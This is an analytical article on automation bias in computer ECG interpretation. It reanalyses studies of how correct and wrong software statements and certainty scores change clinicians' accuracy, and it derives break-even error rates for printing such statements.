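A high score on a normal tracing is a planted wrong statement. "Computer certainty index for a STEMI is 92%" amounts to a confident report of a heart attack that isn't there. A low score on a real STEMI is the opposite error, a confident report that there is no heart attack. Medium scores are harder to place:

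| Tracing | Low score | Medium score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEMI | Wrong: missed disease | Counted as incorrect | Correct |
| Normal | Correct | Counted as incorrect | Wrong: false alarm |
| Borderline | Correct | Left out of the comparison | False alarm, but not clearly classified |

Counting medium scores as incorrect weakens the comparison, because a score of 45% hardly pushes a reader in either direction.

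The yes-or-no question is also a narrow test for the borderline tracings. Knoery (2025), in *Can novel technologies improve the accuracy of pre-hospital diagnosis*, notes that about 25% of patients whose heart attack does not meet the STEMI criteria have a completely blocked artery. A reader who answers "yes" to such a tracing is wrong about the criteria but may be right that the patient needs urgent treatment.

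### The counts contradict the conclusion

Knoery and colleagues conclude that showing a certainty score improved accuracy. They report an odds ratio of 1.063 for a correct reading with a score (95% interval 1.022 to 1.106, p = 0.004). The published abstract repeats both the figure and the conclusion.

Their own counts instead show that accuracy was 5.3 percentage points lower in readings with a score. Participants were right in 1,868 of 2,535 readings with a score (73.7%). They were right in 2,442 readings altogether, which leaves 574 of 727 without a score (79.0%). The odds ratio is about 0.75, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.91.

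The separate results for low, medium and high scores are a useful check on that subtraction. Knoery and colleagues give the number of readings at each level and an odds ratio against no score, from which one can calculate the number of correct readings:

| Score | Readings | Odds ratio against no score | Correct readings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 727 | 1 (baseline) | 574 | 79.0% |
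| Low | 815 | 1.153 | 662 | 81.2% |
| Medium | 906 | 0.793 | 678 | 74.8% |
| High | 814 | 0.492 | 528 | 64.9% |

The three calculated counts, 662, 678 and 528, add up to 1,868. The problem is also visible in the table without any calculation, because two of the three levels have odds ratios below 1 and the third is only slightly above 1. Together they can't plausibly give an overall improvement.

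The 1.063 appears to come from reading a ratio the wrong way round. Of the 820 wrong readings, 667 (81.3%) had a score, compared with 1,868 of the 2,442 correct readings (76.5%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives 1.063, and the usual formula gives the published interval of 1.022 to 1.106. So the figure is a ratio of two shares, not an odds ratio, and it means that wrong readings were more likely than correct ones to have a score. The p-value of 0.004 is right for these counts, but the difference is in the other direction.

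The same mistake may affect the results for each profession. Knoery and colleagues report that cardiology doctors benefited most, with a ratio of 1.156 (p = 0.001). If that ratio is also reversed, these doctors did significantly worse on tracings with a score.

### Do the scores explain the lower accuracy?

Correcting the direction doesn't establish that scores harm readers. The numbers of readings at the four levels are just below 8, 9, 10 and 9 times the number of participants (91), so each tracing seems to have carried the same kind of score for everyone, with eight tracings as controls. Those eight may have been easier to read than the others.

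Suppose accuracy varies between tracings with a standard deviation of 20 points, for reasons unrelated to the scores. If chance decided which tracings received a score, average accuracy could easily differ by up to about 16 points between the 28 tracings with a score and the 8 without. The observed difference is 5.3 points.

The high-score result is larger. Accuracy was 64.9% with a high score and 79.0% with none, a difference of 14.1 points. The odds ratio of 0.49 does not mean that readers were half as accurate. The published p-value is below 0.001, but its calculation assumes that the readings are independent, and the comparison involves nine tracings against eight. On the same assumption about difficulty, chance differences between the tracings could produce a gap of up to about 19 points. High scores may well have misled readers, but these data can't separate that effect from a harder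 set of tracings.

Knoery and colleagues suggest that low scores created doubt and made readers look more carefully, but they did not measure reading times. Readers may instead have taken a 5% certainty index for a STEMI literally, as a confident statement that there was no STEMI, which was correct for most tracings in the survey.

A score was correct if it was high on a STEMI or low on a tracing without one, and the 906 readings with a correct score correspond to ten tracings. Since nine tracings had a low score, the high-score group must have contained one more STEMI than the low-score group. If three of the nine high-score tracings were STEMIs, as an even spread would suggest, then two of the nine low-score ones were. A reader who copied every score would get seven of the nine low-score tracings right and only three of the nine high-score ones. Even a mild tendency to follow the scores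 would therefore raise accuracy on low-score tracings and lower it on high-score ones, even if no reader examined the tracings more carefully.

However, such a tendency should also make readers more accurate when the score was correct than when it was incorrect, and Knoery and colleagues found no significant difference (ratio 1.028, p = 0.615). The interval around this ratio, 0.923 to 1.145, is too narrow for an odds ratio from 1,992 readings, so the direction of the difference is uncertain too. But a p-value that high implies a difference of only about one point either way. Readers may have mostly ignored the scores, or they may have followed them and the tracings with incorrect scores were easier.

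An analyst with the original answers could count how often participants answered "yes" at each score level for each kind of tracing. If high scores mislead readers, "yes" should be more common on normal tracings with high scores than on normal tracings with low ones, and the same should hold for STEMIs. Each group would contain only a few tracings, so the result would still be imprecise, but it would separate the help from a correct high score from the harm from a false one.

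Readers' confidence in their answers did not differ significantly between those shown a certainty score and those shown none (p = 0.528), or between correct and incorrect scores (p = 0.812). Knoery and colleagues suggest the first result may mean that scores reduce automation bias, but it could equally mean that participants paid little attention to the scores.

### When a certainty score could help

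Experiments with invented scores can show how readers react to a number, but not whether a real score would protect them. How useful a real score is depends on whether it is **calibrated**, meaning that statements scored 90% are right about 90% of the time. The scores in the survey were far from calibrated. By the counts above, at most six of the nine tracings scored 80% or more could have shown a STEMI, and probably fewer did.

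Suppose instead that a program prints 100 diagnoses, 80 with a certainty of 95% and 20 with a certainty of 60%, and that both figures are accurate. Four of the first group and eight of the second are wrong. The idea is attractive because a reader who takes extra care over the 20 less certain diagnoses, a fifth of the tracings, can catch up to two-thirds of the errors.

The other four errors have a score of 95%, which may make them harder to reject than if they had no score. If wrong statements without scores lowered accuracy by 8 points, adding scores might shrink the fall to 2 points for the eight uncertain errors but increase it to 20 for the four confident ones. The average fall over all twelve would still be 8 points, so the scores would not have reduced the overall harm. Readers might also benefit less from the 12 correct diagnoses with a score of 60% if they dismissed them too readily.

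To find out which effect is larger, an experimenter would need a program's real scores, checked for calibration beforehand. Readers would see the same tracings with no statement, with the statement alone, and with the statement and its score, in rotated order. Reporting the rise and the fall separately for high and low scores would show whether readers were using the score to decide when to check. For chest pain, the experimenter should also ask what readers would do for the patient, since a reader who sees "95% certain" instead of "60% certain" may make the same diagnosis but still send the patient for a procedure.

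## Calculating the net effect

Lists of diagnoses and certainty scores are meant to make wrong statements less harmful. A hospital that prints ordinary computer statements also needs to know whether the gains from correct ones outweigh the losses from wrong ones. If an experiment has separate figures for how much correct statements raise readers' accuracy and how much wrong ones lower it, the hospital can calculate the net effect for any error rate, including rates the experiment didn't test.

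### The formula

Let *q* be the share of computer statements that are wrong, so that 1 − *q* is the share that are correct. Accuracy goes up by the rise on the correct share and down by the fall on the wrong share. Over all tracings, therefore:

net effect = (1 − *q*) × rise − *q* × fall

Unaided accuracy is part of both the aided and unaided totals, so it cancels in the subtraction. The result holds in a hospital only if the experimenters measured the rise in accuracy on tracings like those the software gets right there, and the fall on tracings like those it gets wrong.

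The net effect is zero when (1 − *q*) × rise equals *q* × fall. Solving for *q* gives the break-even error rate:

break-even *q* = rise / (rise + fall)

A reader who scores 60% alone and always copies the computer statement gains 40 points when the statement is correct and loses 60 when it is wrong. Copying breaks even at an error rate of 40%, because the software then also scores 60%, and it helps only when the software does better than that.

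The residents in the 2003 trial had a rise of 15.0 points and a fall of 8.4, so their break-even error rate is 15.0 / 23.4, or 64%. The fall is the less certain estimate, because its 95% interval runs from a loss of about 19 points to a gain of about 2.5. The table shows how much this uncertainty changes the net effect at three error rates.

| Share of wrong statements | Fall of 8.4 points | Fall of 19 points | Gain of 2.5 points instead of a fall |
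|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | +12.0 | +10.6 | +13.4 |
| 39% | +5.9 | +1.7 | +10.1 |
| 50% | +3.3 | −2.0 | +8.8 |
| **Break-even** | **64%** | **44%** | **None** |

At an error rate of 13%, the size of the fall makes little difference to the net effect because few statements are wrong. At 50%, even the direction of the net effect is uncertain.

These ranges leave out any uncertainty in the 15.0-point rise. If the rise had a margin of error of 6 points either way, for example, that alone would give the net effect at 13% a margin of about 5 points. An experimenter who only wants the average effect of fairly accurate software should therefore focus on measuring the rise. The fall becomes important when the software is often wrong or its errors do serious harm.

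The formula also assumes that the software comments on every finding, which it probably didn't in the 2003 trial. If the software had omitted nothing, the trial's overall gain of 6.5 points would mean that 36% of the statements were wrong. With omissions, the net effect is *c* × rise − *q* × fall − *m* × loss. Here *c*, *q* and *m* are the shares of findings that the software states correctly, states wrongly or omits, and the loss is the drop in accuracy on omitted findings.

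The estimates from Brno give higher break-even rates, 83% for cardiology fellows and 86% for the others, because the rise there was so large. These rates depend heavily on the scoring. If "almost correct" answers are accepted, the least favourable estimates for cardiology fellows are a rise of 15 points and a fall of 28, which would give a break-even rate of 35%.

### When an error does more harm than a correction does good

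So far, each correct answer lost has cancelled one gained. That is reasonable if the answers matter equally. But a correct statement may only help a reader add a minor conduction fault to the diagnosis, while a false "normal ECG" may lead the reader to miss a heart attack. One way to allow for this is to multiply the fall by a weight, *w*, the number of corrections needed to make up for one lost correct answer. The break-even error rate becomes:

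break-even *q* = rise / (rise + *w* × fall)

| Weight *w* | Break-even with a fall of 8.4 points | Break-even with a fall of 19 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 44% |
| 2 | 47% | 28% |
| 5 | 26% | 14% |
| 10 | 15% | 7% |

With a weight of 10, software that is wrong 13% of the time has a slight net benefit if the fall in accuracy is 8.4 points, but a clear net harm if it is 19. Uncertainty about the size of the fall hardly mattered for the unweighted average, but with this weighting it can reverse the conclusion.

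Nobody has an objective value for *w*, but a group of clinicians may find it easier to say whether it is above or below the break-even point than to agree on an exact value. At an error rate of 13%, the 2003 figures give a net benefit unless losing one correct finding is more than about 12 times as bad as gaining one is good. At an error rate of 39%, the break-even point falls to about 2.8.

Putting a single weight on the fall can also be unfair to the software, because some correct statements prevent disasters. A reader who notices a heart attack because of a correct statement gains as much as another reader loses by missing the same heart attack. It is better to weight each diagnosis by its importance to the patient and apply that weight to both gains and losses. Analysts could do this roughly with the Brno graders' "dangerously incorrect" category by counting how many dangerous readings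 the correct statements prevented and how many the wrong ones caused.

A weight cannot correct for harm that the measure misses altogether. The false statement in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* changed the residents' choice of treatment but had no detectable effect on their readings, so even a large weight would multiply a number that might be zero. To calculate the net effect on treatment decisions, an experimenter can apply the same formula to the share of patients who would get the right treatment, but this requires a condition with correct statements, which the 2009 trial did not have.

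### Why each diagnosis needs its own error rate

The error rates of 13% and 39% in the first table come from tests of real software, but those tests counted different things. Poon, Okin and Kligfield (2005) checked the computer's rhythm diagnosis on 4,297 consecutive ECGs and found 13.2% wrong, or 7.8% not counting mistakes about pacemakers. GE made the software. At least half of US hospitals and cardiologists used GE's system, according to a release about the study from the researchers' hospital, NewYork-Presbyterian. Kligfield said in the release that GE was working on the problem, so the error rate may well be out of date.

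The 39% comes from *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, which tested one machine, the Cardioexpress SL12. The 526 patients were adults with cardiovascular complaints. Their average age was 58, and 55% had high blood pressure. Two cardiologists checked the readings without seeing the computer's answer. The software was wrong for 31.7% of patients under 60 and 46.4% of older ones. The paper gives 208 misread tracings in one place and 193 in another, so the overall rate is between 37% and 40%.

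That rate is the share of *tracings* with at least one error, but the rise and fall in the 2003 trial are for individual *findings*. If each tracing had three statements, each with an independent 15% chance of being wrong, 39% of tracings would contain an error. The right *q* for the 2003 figures would then be 15% rather than 39%, and the net gain would be 11.5 points instead of 5.9.

The error rate also depends on case mix, meaning which diagnoses are in the set and how common they are. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* cites an earlier test in which software misread only 206 of 2,072 tracings (9.9%). According to Grauer, Kravitz and colleagues (1989) in *Potential Benefits of a Computer ECG Interpretation System for Primary Care Physicians*, programs are very good at recognising a normal ECG and much worse at complex rhythm disorders, so the same program has a lower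 error rate in a population with many healthy people.

The error rate can vary even for a single diagnosis. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* covered every ECG in one primary care region. Of the patients with a computer diagnosis of either arrhythmia, 9% had a false one, and the software was wrong more often about flutter than fibrillation. Bogun and colleagues (2004) found that 19% of 2,298 computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation were wrong.

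The most extreme example is a recent AI program. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection*, describe MyoECG, which estimates from an ECG whether a patient has cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. In their test with cardiologists, 64.5% of the patients had the disease, and the program was right about 82.9% of them. They also ran it at the same threshold on three large collections of ECGs in which the disease was rare:

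| Collection | Patients with cardiomyopathy | Positive results that were wrong | Negative results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 0.2% | 98.4% | 0.1% |
| MIMIC | 0.9% | 95.4% | 0.4% |
| Harvard–Emory | 2.4% | 89.0% | 1.1% |

When almost everyone is healthy, even a low rate of false alarms produces many more false positives than there are real cases. In UK Biobank, positive results would improve readers' average accuracy only if a correct one raised it at least 60 times as much as a wrong one lowered it. The program could still be useful for choosing which patients need a scan, as Ding and colleagues propose, because a false alarm can be acceptable if the scan is safe and affordable. But readers can't tell from the overall error rate how much to trust a positive result.

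For a given diagnosis, *q* is the share of the software's statements of that diagnosis that are wrong. Published error counts often don't supply it. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, 31 of the 193 misread tracings had a false finding of ischaemia. If the software reported ischaemia on 62 tracings in total, *q* would be a half, but if it reported ischaemia on 310, *q* would be a tenth.

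The calculation also needs separate figures for each diagnosis, showing how much correct computer statements raise readers' accuracy and how much wrong ones lower it. The invented example below has 1,000 computer statements, most of them about normal rhythm, which readers rarely misread without the computer's help.

| Computer statement | Number | Share wrong | Rise | Fall | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
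| Normal rhythm | 800 | 2% | 2 points | 10 points | +1.8 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 150 | 20% | 15 points | 10 points | +10.0 |
| A rare rhythm disorder | 50 | 70% | 30 points | 15 points | −1.5 |
| All statements | 1,000 | 8.1% | | | +2.8 |

An experimenter might test equal numbers of each diagnosis, as a small experiment often must to include any rare ones. The average rise is then 15.7 points and the average fall is 11.7. Combining these with the overall error rate of 8.1% gives a net gain of 13.5 points, almost five times the true figure. The result is too high because the rise comes from a set with many difficult diagnoses, while the error rate comes from a hospital where most are easy.

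### Studies that measured the overall effect

Researchers can also measure the average that the formula predicts directly, by comparing readings with and without the software's ordinary mixture of right and wrong statements. Brailer and colleagues did this with matched pairs of ECGs. Such a result applies to the mixture of statements in the ECGs tested, and one can't adjust it for better or worse software without knowing the error rate.

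Goodacre and colleagues stated that two of the 50 computer reports they used (4%) contained a major error. Junior doctors made major errors in 18.4% of their readings with the report and 22.4% without it. Their readings were completely correct 41.6% of the time with the report and 36.4% without it. Both differences favoured the report, but neither was statistically significant (p = 0.13 and 0.15).

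With 4% of statements wrong, the 2003 figures predict a gain of about 14 points. Major errors actually fell by 4 points, and even a generous margin of 7 points either way would not reach 14. The two trials scored answers differently, so their results need not match exactly. Only two reports were wrong, so they can't explain much of the gap. It is more likely that correct reports helped these doctors less than they helped the 2003 residents. A doctor who copied every report would have made major errors on 4% of the tracings, so the doctors must have overlooked or rejected much of the correct advice.

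*Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger benefit. The 892 participants included resident physicians, medical students, nurses and cardiology trainees. With the computer report, accuracy improved by 15.1% (95% interval 14.3 to 16.0) and participants took 52 seconds less per ECG. Medical students improved most, by 19.9%, and cardiology trainees least, by 10.9%.

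All the participants read 30 ECGs without the report and then reread them with it. Some of the gain in accuracy and some of the time saved could therefore have come from seeing the tracings a second time. The narrow interval describes how precisely Kashou and colleagues measured the difference, not what caused it. They could have separated the two causes by asking a random half of the participants to reread the ECGs without the report. If accuracy in that half rose by 5 points, for example, the report would account for about 10 of the 15 points gained.

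The number of tracings is also small for such a precise result. If the gain varied between tracings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for other ECGs of the same kind would be about 5.6 points either way, no matter how many people took part. The gain also depends on how many of the 30 reports were wrong, so it can't be applied to a hospital without comparing error rates.

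Four of the study's authors worked for the manufacturer GE HealthCare, which had also given research funding to Kashou, who runs an ECG teaching company. One of the four, Ian Rowlandson, was GE's chief scientist for diagnostic cardiology, according to Mayo Clinic's *Computerized ECG interpretation software*, which adds that GE supplies the clinic's ECG technology. GE HealthCare promotes the results on its website in *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?*, which cites improvements of "up to 19.9%". These links don't make the results wrong, but they are a reason to want an independent repetition, preferably one that reverses the order of the readings for half the participants and lists the software's errors.

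In *Tell Me or Show Me?* (Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues, 2025), no physician read the same ECG twice. Each physician diagnosed nine ECGs, three with no help, three with the relevant parts of the tracing marked and three with a written diagnosis. Every ECG appeared equally often in each condition. Among the 21 physicians with complete data, average accuracy was 56% with no help, 66% with the markings and 80% with the diagnosis. Only the difference between 56% and 80% was statistically significant.

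The diagnoses in this experiment were always correct, although the physicians had been told that they came from "a very good but not perfect algorithm". Because *q* was zero, the net effect equals the rise, about 24 points, and the experiment did not measure the fall. If the fall were 8.4 points, as in 2003, the same rise would give a net gain of about 20 points at an error rate of 13%. A fall of 40 points would fit the data equally well and would reduce the gain to about 16 points.

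Physicians still lost a fifth of the marks when shown the correct diagnosis. Some said they made their own interpretation before considering the suggestion. Eye tracking gives some support for this, since physicians spent about the same share of their time on the relevant parts of the tracing with the written diagnosis (32%) as with no help (31%). Interpreting the tracing independently limits how much a correct statement raises scores, and presumably how much a wrong one lowers them.

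### Counting reversals

The rise and the fall are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. Comparing each reader's two answers to the same tracing gives the number of **reversals**, which are wrong answers that became right and right answers that became wrong. In the MyoECG experiment, six cardiologists read 403 ECGs alone, then read them again a month later, in a new random order, with the program's estimate and classification. This produced 2,418 pairs of readings. Ding and colleagues reported 317 corrections and 100 new errors. The numbers of answers that stayed right and stayed wrong can be calculated from the cardiologists' unaided accuracy of 64.6%.

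| | Right with MyoECG | Wrong with MyoECG |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | about 1,462 | 100 |
| **Wrong alone** | 317 | about 539 |

The net gain is 217 correct readings, or 9 percentage points. Corrections outnumbered new errors for all six cardiologists. They corrected 37% of their initially wrong readings and changed 6% of their initially correct readings to wrong ones. The program did more good than harm unless a new error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a correction does good.

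The table doesn't show whether the program was right in each case. It was wrong on 69 of the 403 tracings, which gives 414 readings with a wrong output and 2,004 with a correct one. If all 100 new errors occurred with wrong outputs and all 317 corrections with correct ones, accuracy fell 24 points with wrong outputs and rose 16 points with correct ones, and the break-even error rate would be 40%. But the net gain would be the same if accuracy didn't change with wrong outputs and rose 11 points with correct ones. Ding and colleagues could determine the actual changes by splitting the table according to whether the program's output was correct.

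Some reversals would also happen without the program, because people sometimes give a different answer when they read the same ECG again. Grauer and colleagues cite a range of 10% to 20% for this inconsistency, and the cardiologists changed 17% of their answers, which is within that range. If 10% had changed for no particular reason, roughly evenly in both directions, there would have been about 120 new errors without the program. So MyoECG may have caused few of the 100 new errors, or may even have prevented others.

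Random changes of mind can't easily explain why corrections were three times as common as new errors. Practice could explain part of the difference, because everyone read the ECGs alone first, though the cardiologists received no feedback and had a month to forget. A control group that read the ECGs twice without the program would show how many corrections and new errors to expect from rereading alone.

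Grauer and colleagues used a method that leaves less room for random changes. Two primary care physicians wrote down their interpretations of 115 ECGs, then received them back with the computer's analysis attached and could revise them. The physicians made 132 changes, of which 119 brought them closer to the computer. Sixty-six changes brought them closer to two expert readers and 22 took them further away, again a ratio of three to one. However, the experts agreed completely on only 25 of the 115 ECGs, so agreement with them is an imperfect measure of accuracy. Grauer and colleagues also suspected that writing down an answer made the physicians defensive about it, which would reduce reversals in both directions.

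### Is an average gain enough?

The average effect makes a strong case for printing computer statements. Every direct comparison above favoured them, although some of the differences could be due to chance and others partly to practice. With the 2003 figures and an error rate of 13%, 1,000 statements would produce about 131 additional correct findings and 11 lost ones. Withholding the statements would prevent the 11 losses but give up the 131 gains, some of which may be heart attacks that a tired doctor would otherwise have missed. Clinicians who ignore the statements also give up those gains. Participants in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, the interview study by Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues, described the software as "wildly inaccurate" and "dangerous", but a bad experience with one false alarm doesn't show how often correct statements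 helped.

The opposing argument is that those 131 and 11 findings may not be equally important. Grauer and colleagues judged 63 of the primary care physicians' 132 changes to be unimportant and only 14 to be clearly important. If most gains are refinements and a few of the losses are missed heart attacks or unnecessary procedures, patients can be harmed even when the average effect is positive. The losses also fall unevenly, because software makes more mistakes with older patients and with certain diagnoses. The average benefit is not always large, either. *Accuracy and reliability of using computerized interpretation of electrocardiograms for routine examinations*, an older assessment by the Alberta Heritage Foundation for Medical Research, concluded that the technology had not brought a major improvement in diagnostic accuracy.

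The two cases conflict less than they seem to, because a hospital can print some statements and suppress others. In the invented example with 1,000 statements, the software reported a rare rhythm disorder 50 times and was wrong 35 times. Those 50 statements produced about 4.5 additional correct readings and 5.3 lost ones. Suppressing them would raise average accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which no experiment of ordinary size could detect. But if each loss were five times as serious as a gain, suppressing them would prevent 26 units of harm and forgo 4.5 units of benefit.

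## Judging whether the results hold in clinical practice

A hospital that uses the experimental fall of about 8 points in its own calculation assumes that its doctors respond to wrong statements as the readers did. But experimental readers usually have no patient, no queue and nothing at stake, and they see far more errors than a working doctor does. Some of these differences probably make the measured fall larger than it would be on a ward, and others probably make it smaller. Most of the evidence about these differences comes from other kinds of decision support.

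### No patient and no earlier ECG

On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient, wait for a blood test, record a second ECG or find last year's. If the computer prints "acute infarct" on a tracing that looks the same as one from three years ago, the heart attack is unlikely to be new. Readers who have only the tracing can't make this comparison, so experiments probably exaggerate how much wrong statements reduce accuracy. *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, a study in which cardiologists also read ECGs without clinical data, lists this as a limitation, but its design can't show how much the missing information mattered.

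Background information can also support a wrong statement. In the 2009 trial, the patient's chest pain made the false diagnosis of a heart attack more believable. In other cases, the background does little to support or contradict the statement. About half of the Swedish patients whom the software wrongly labelled with atrial fibrillation or flutter had come for a routine visit, and only 3% because of palpitations.

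Doctors at work can also ask a colleague, which most experiments don't allow. According to *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, the Swedish physicians consulted a cardiologist about nine of the wrong statements, and all nine patients received the right diagnosis. However, a doctor has to doubt a statement before asking about it, so a second opinion offers little protection against the most convincing errors.

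### Time pressure and interruptions

The Brno fellows had no time limit. A hurried doctor would presumably check less, so wrong computer statements would reduce accuracy more on a ward than they did in the experiment. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, describes over-reliance on automation as a particular problem under time pressure or high workload. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when they are doing several tasks at once and are at the end of a shift.

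Direct tests support this idea less than one might expect. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, found that wrong advice increased prescribing errors, but that interruptions and more complex tasks did not change its influence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that the effect may depend on the task.

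Researchers also disagree about whether people must be busy with other tasks to over-rely on automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations in which other tasks compete for the operator's attention. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the research and found automation bias in people doing a single task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to check, so working in a quiet room doesn't guarantee that people will avoid it.

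Based on counts that Chiu and colleagues published from hospital records in Los Angeles, physicians changed 32.0% of computer statements on ECGs recorded outside normal hours and 30.4% of the others. These rates show no sign that physicians check less at night, but the comparison is rough. Patients who need an ECG at night may be sicker and have more complicated tracings, and a physician may not have read the tracing until the next morning. Wrong computer statements probably reduce readers' accuracy somewhat more under time pressure, but nobody has measured how much more for ECGs.

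### Nothing at stake, and a known test

A reader's mistake in an experiment harms no patient. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a study of personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which people relied less on automation when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions or for overall performance. If the same is true of doctors, they check computer statements more carefully at work than in experiments, and wrong statements reduce their accuracy less.

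Responsibility can also make a doctor more likely to follow the computer's statement. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that a clinician may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one. A doctor who sends a patient home despite a printed "ACUTE MI" leaves a record of having overruled the machine. Experiments in which readers face no consequences could therefore overstate a false alarm's effect on diagnosis and understate its effect on treatment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that the size of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface, and makes no general claim about direction.

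Readers also know they are being tested, so they may look harder at each tracing than they would at work, which would make the measured fall in accuracy too small. This may apply especially to ECGs, because several of the British clinicians whom Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues interviewed had learned as students or trainees to ignore the computer statement, and people are most likely to do as they were taught when a task feels like an exam. This is only a plausible argument, because none of the main ECG experiments compared readers who knew about the test with readers who didn't.

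### Many more errors than usual

Half the single statements in Brno were wrong, compared with about 9% of the atrial fibrillation and flutter statements in Sweden. If that made the fellows wary, the measured fall again underestimates the fall in practice. According to AHRQ, clinicians may become less vigilant when a program rarely makes mistakes, and miss the few that occur.

A recent experiment with fetal ultrasound fits this pattern. The AI program in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers followed it in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. The Brno fellows agreed with only 31% to 42% of wrong statements. But the ultrasound readers may have found the images harder, and nobody can say from these percentages how many would have made the same mistakes unaided.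 (The paper also says that readers did not follow 30% of the false alarms, which can't be right if they followed 76%.)

Readers can learn distrust only from errors they notice, and the Brno fellows received no results until the end. Even feedback may not be enough to teach distrust. DHInsights (2026) describes two experiments in which doctors trusted an AI program's classification of patients over their own evidence, including one in which the treatment did nothing. The 50 wrong statements that each fellow saw may therefore have caused less suspicion than one would expect from so many errors. If the answer sheets record the order of the tracings, an analyst could check whether agreement with wrong statements declined during Phase 2.

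### An unusual mixture of diagnoses

Nearly nine in ten of the Brno tracings were abnormal. By contrast, early beats accounted for just over half of the Swedish errors, usually in an otherwise normal rhythm, and 12 of the 27 false reports of atrial flutter were on a normal rhythm. Brno therefore provides little evidence about one of the most common mistakes in practice, reporting a rhythm disorder in a patient who doesn't have one.

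A test set full of rare diagnoses could exaggerate or understate the fall in accuracy that wrong statements cause. Readers who get a rare disorder right only 20% of the time unaided can lose at most 20 percentage points, whereas their accuracy on a normal rhythm can fall much further. But they are also more likely to recognise a normal rhythm with confidence and reject the wrong statement. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a report that automation bias is particularly strong in ambiguous cases and for uncommon conditions. If so, such a set would exaggerate the fall.

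A distorted mix of cases also changes which statements readers believe. Patel, summarising the 2025 comparison of physicians and an AI program on heart attack decisions, notes that about half of its ECGs came from patients with a blocked artery, a proportion the researchers set artificially. If half the tracings in a planted-error experiment showed heart attacks, readers would have good reason to believe another report of one. The experiment would then overestimate how persuasive false alarms are in practice and underestimate how persuasive a false "normal ECG" is. *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice*, an interview study, recommends that evaluations include emergency settings, uncommon conditions, poor signals and misplaced electrodes.

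### Mostly junior readers

Most of the readers in the 2003, 2009 and Brno experiments were residents or fellows. If experience protects doctors from wrong computer statements, accuracy would fall less in a hospital where senior cardiologists read the ECGs. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes the evidence as conflicting. Doctors rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions, but long familiarity with it can also make them doubt their instincts and accept inaccurate information.

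Skilled readers also start with more correct answers, so wrong computer statements can mislead them in more cases. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite a mammography study by Povyakalo and colleagues in which computer prompts changed the share of cancers that readers found. The share rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but fell by 14.5 points among the six who were best at it. These figures average over right and wrong prompts, so the 14.5-point drop isn't a "fall" as defined here, but it is a reason not to assume that experts are safe.

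Being fully qualified didn't protect the family physicians and internists in the 1995 trial from the computer's errors either. According to the Swedish paper, the computer's rhythm diagnosis was wrong on two of the ECGs in that trial, and only 24% of physicians corrected one error and 10% the other. We can't tell whether, or by how much, the wrong diagnoses reduced accuracy without knowing how many physicians in the group without reports got the same rhythms right.

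### Uncorrected errors in practice

Real patient records provide a partial check on all these differences at once, because the doctors had patients, deadlines and responsibilities and did not know anyone would study their readings. Three studies have counted how often physicians left a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation uncorrected. The hospital figures come from Bogun and colleagues (2004) and a later study by Bae and colleagues, both as quoted in the Swedish paper.

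| Setting | Share of computer statements that were wrong | Wrong statements left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish primary care | 9% | 47% |
| Hospital (Bogun and colleagues) | 19% | 24% |
| Hospital (Bae and colleagues) | 9% | 15% |

The Swedish rate of 47% is based on the 77 of 89 wrong statements for which physicians had recorded their own interpretation, and 36 of those interpretations repeated the error. Dividing 36 by all 89 gives 40%, but this assumes that physicians caught the error in the other 12 cases. If they missed it in all 12, the rate would be 54%.

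Readers in the experiments agreed with wrong computer statements between 31% of the time (the Brno cardiology fellows) and 68% of the time (the 2003 residents). The Swedish rate falls within that range and the two hospital rates fall below it. So the artificial conditions don't seem to have produced very unrealistic behaviour, though they may exaggerate how often hospital doctors accept errors. The hospital rates may also be lower because the errors were easier to spot. How often the software was wrong can't be the main reason for the differences between the three studies, because it was wrong equally often in Sweden and in the study by Bae and colleagues.

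Some of these physicians would have made the same mistake without the statement. In the 2003 trial, residents made the same errors about half as often when they couldn't see the statements. If that were also true in Sweden, the statements would account for about 18 of the 36 uncorrected errors. In the 2009 trial, 42% of residents misread the tracing without a statement and about 49% with one. At that ratio, the statements would account for only about 5 of the 36.

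Researchers could narrow this range by showing the 89 Swedish tracings, without any computer statement, to other primary care physicians. Some of the tracings are hard to read. In one, small P waves are visible mainly in a single lead, and in another, a P wave comes so long before the QRS complex that a reader could easily overlook the connection. If many physicians diagnosed atrial fibrillation from these tracings unaided, less of the error could be attributed to the software.

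The Swedish study also included only ECGs on which the software reported atrial fibrillation or flutter, so it can't show how often physicians missed these disorders when the software had missed them too.

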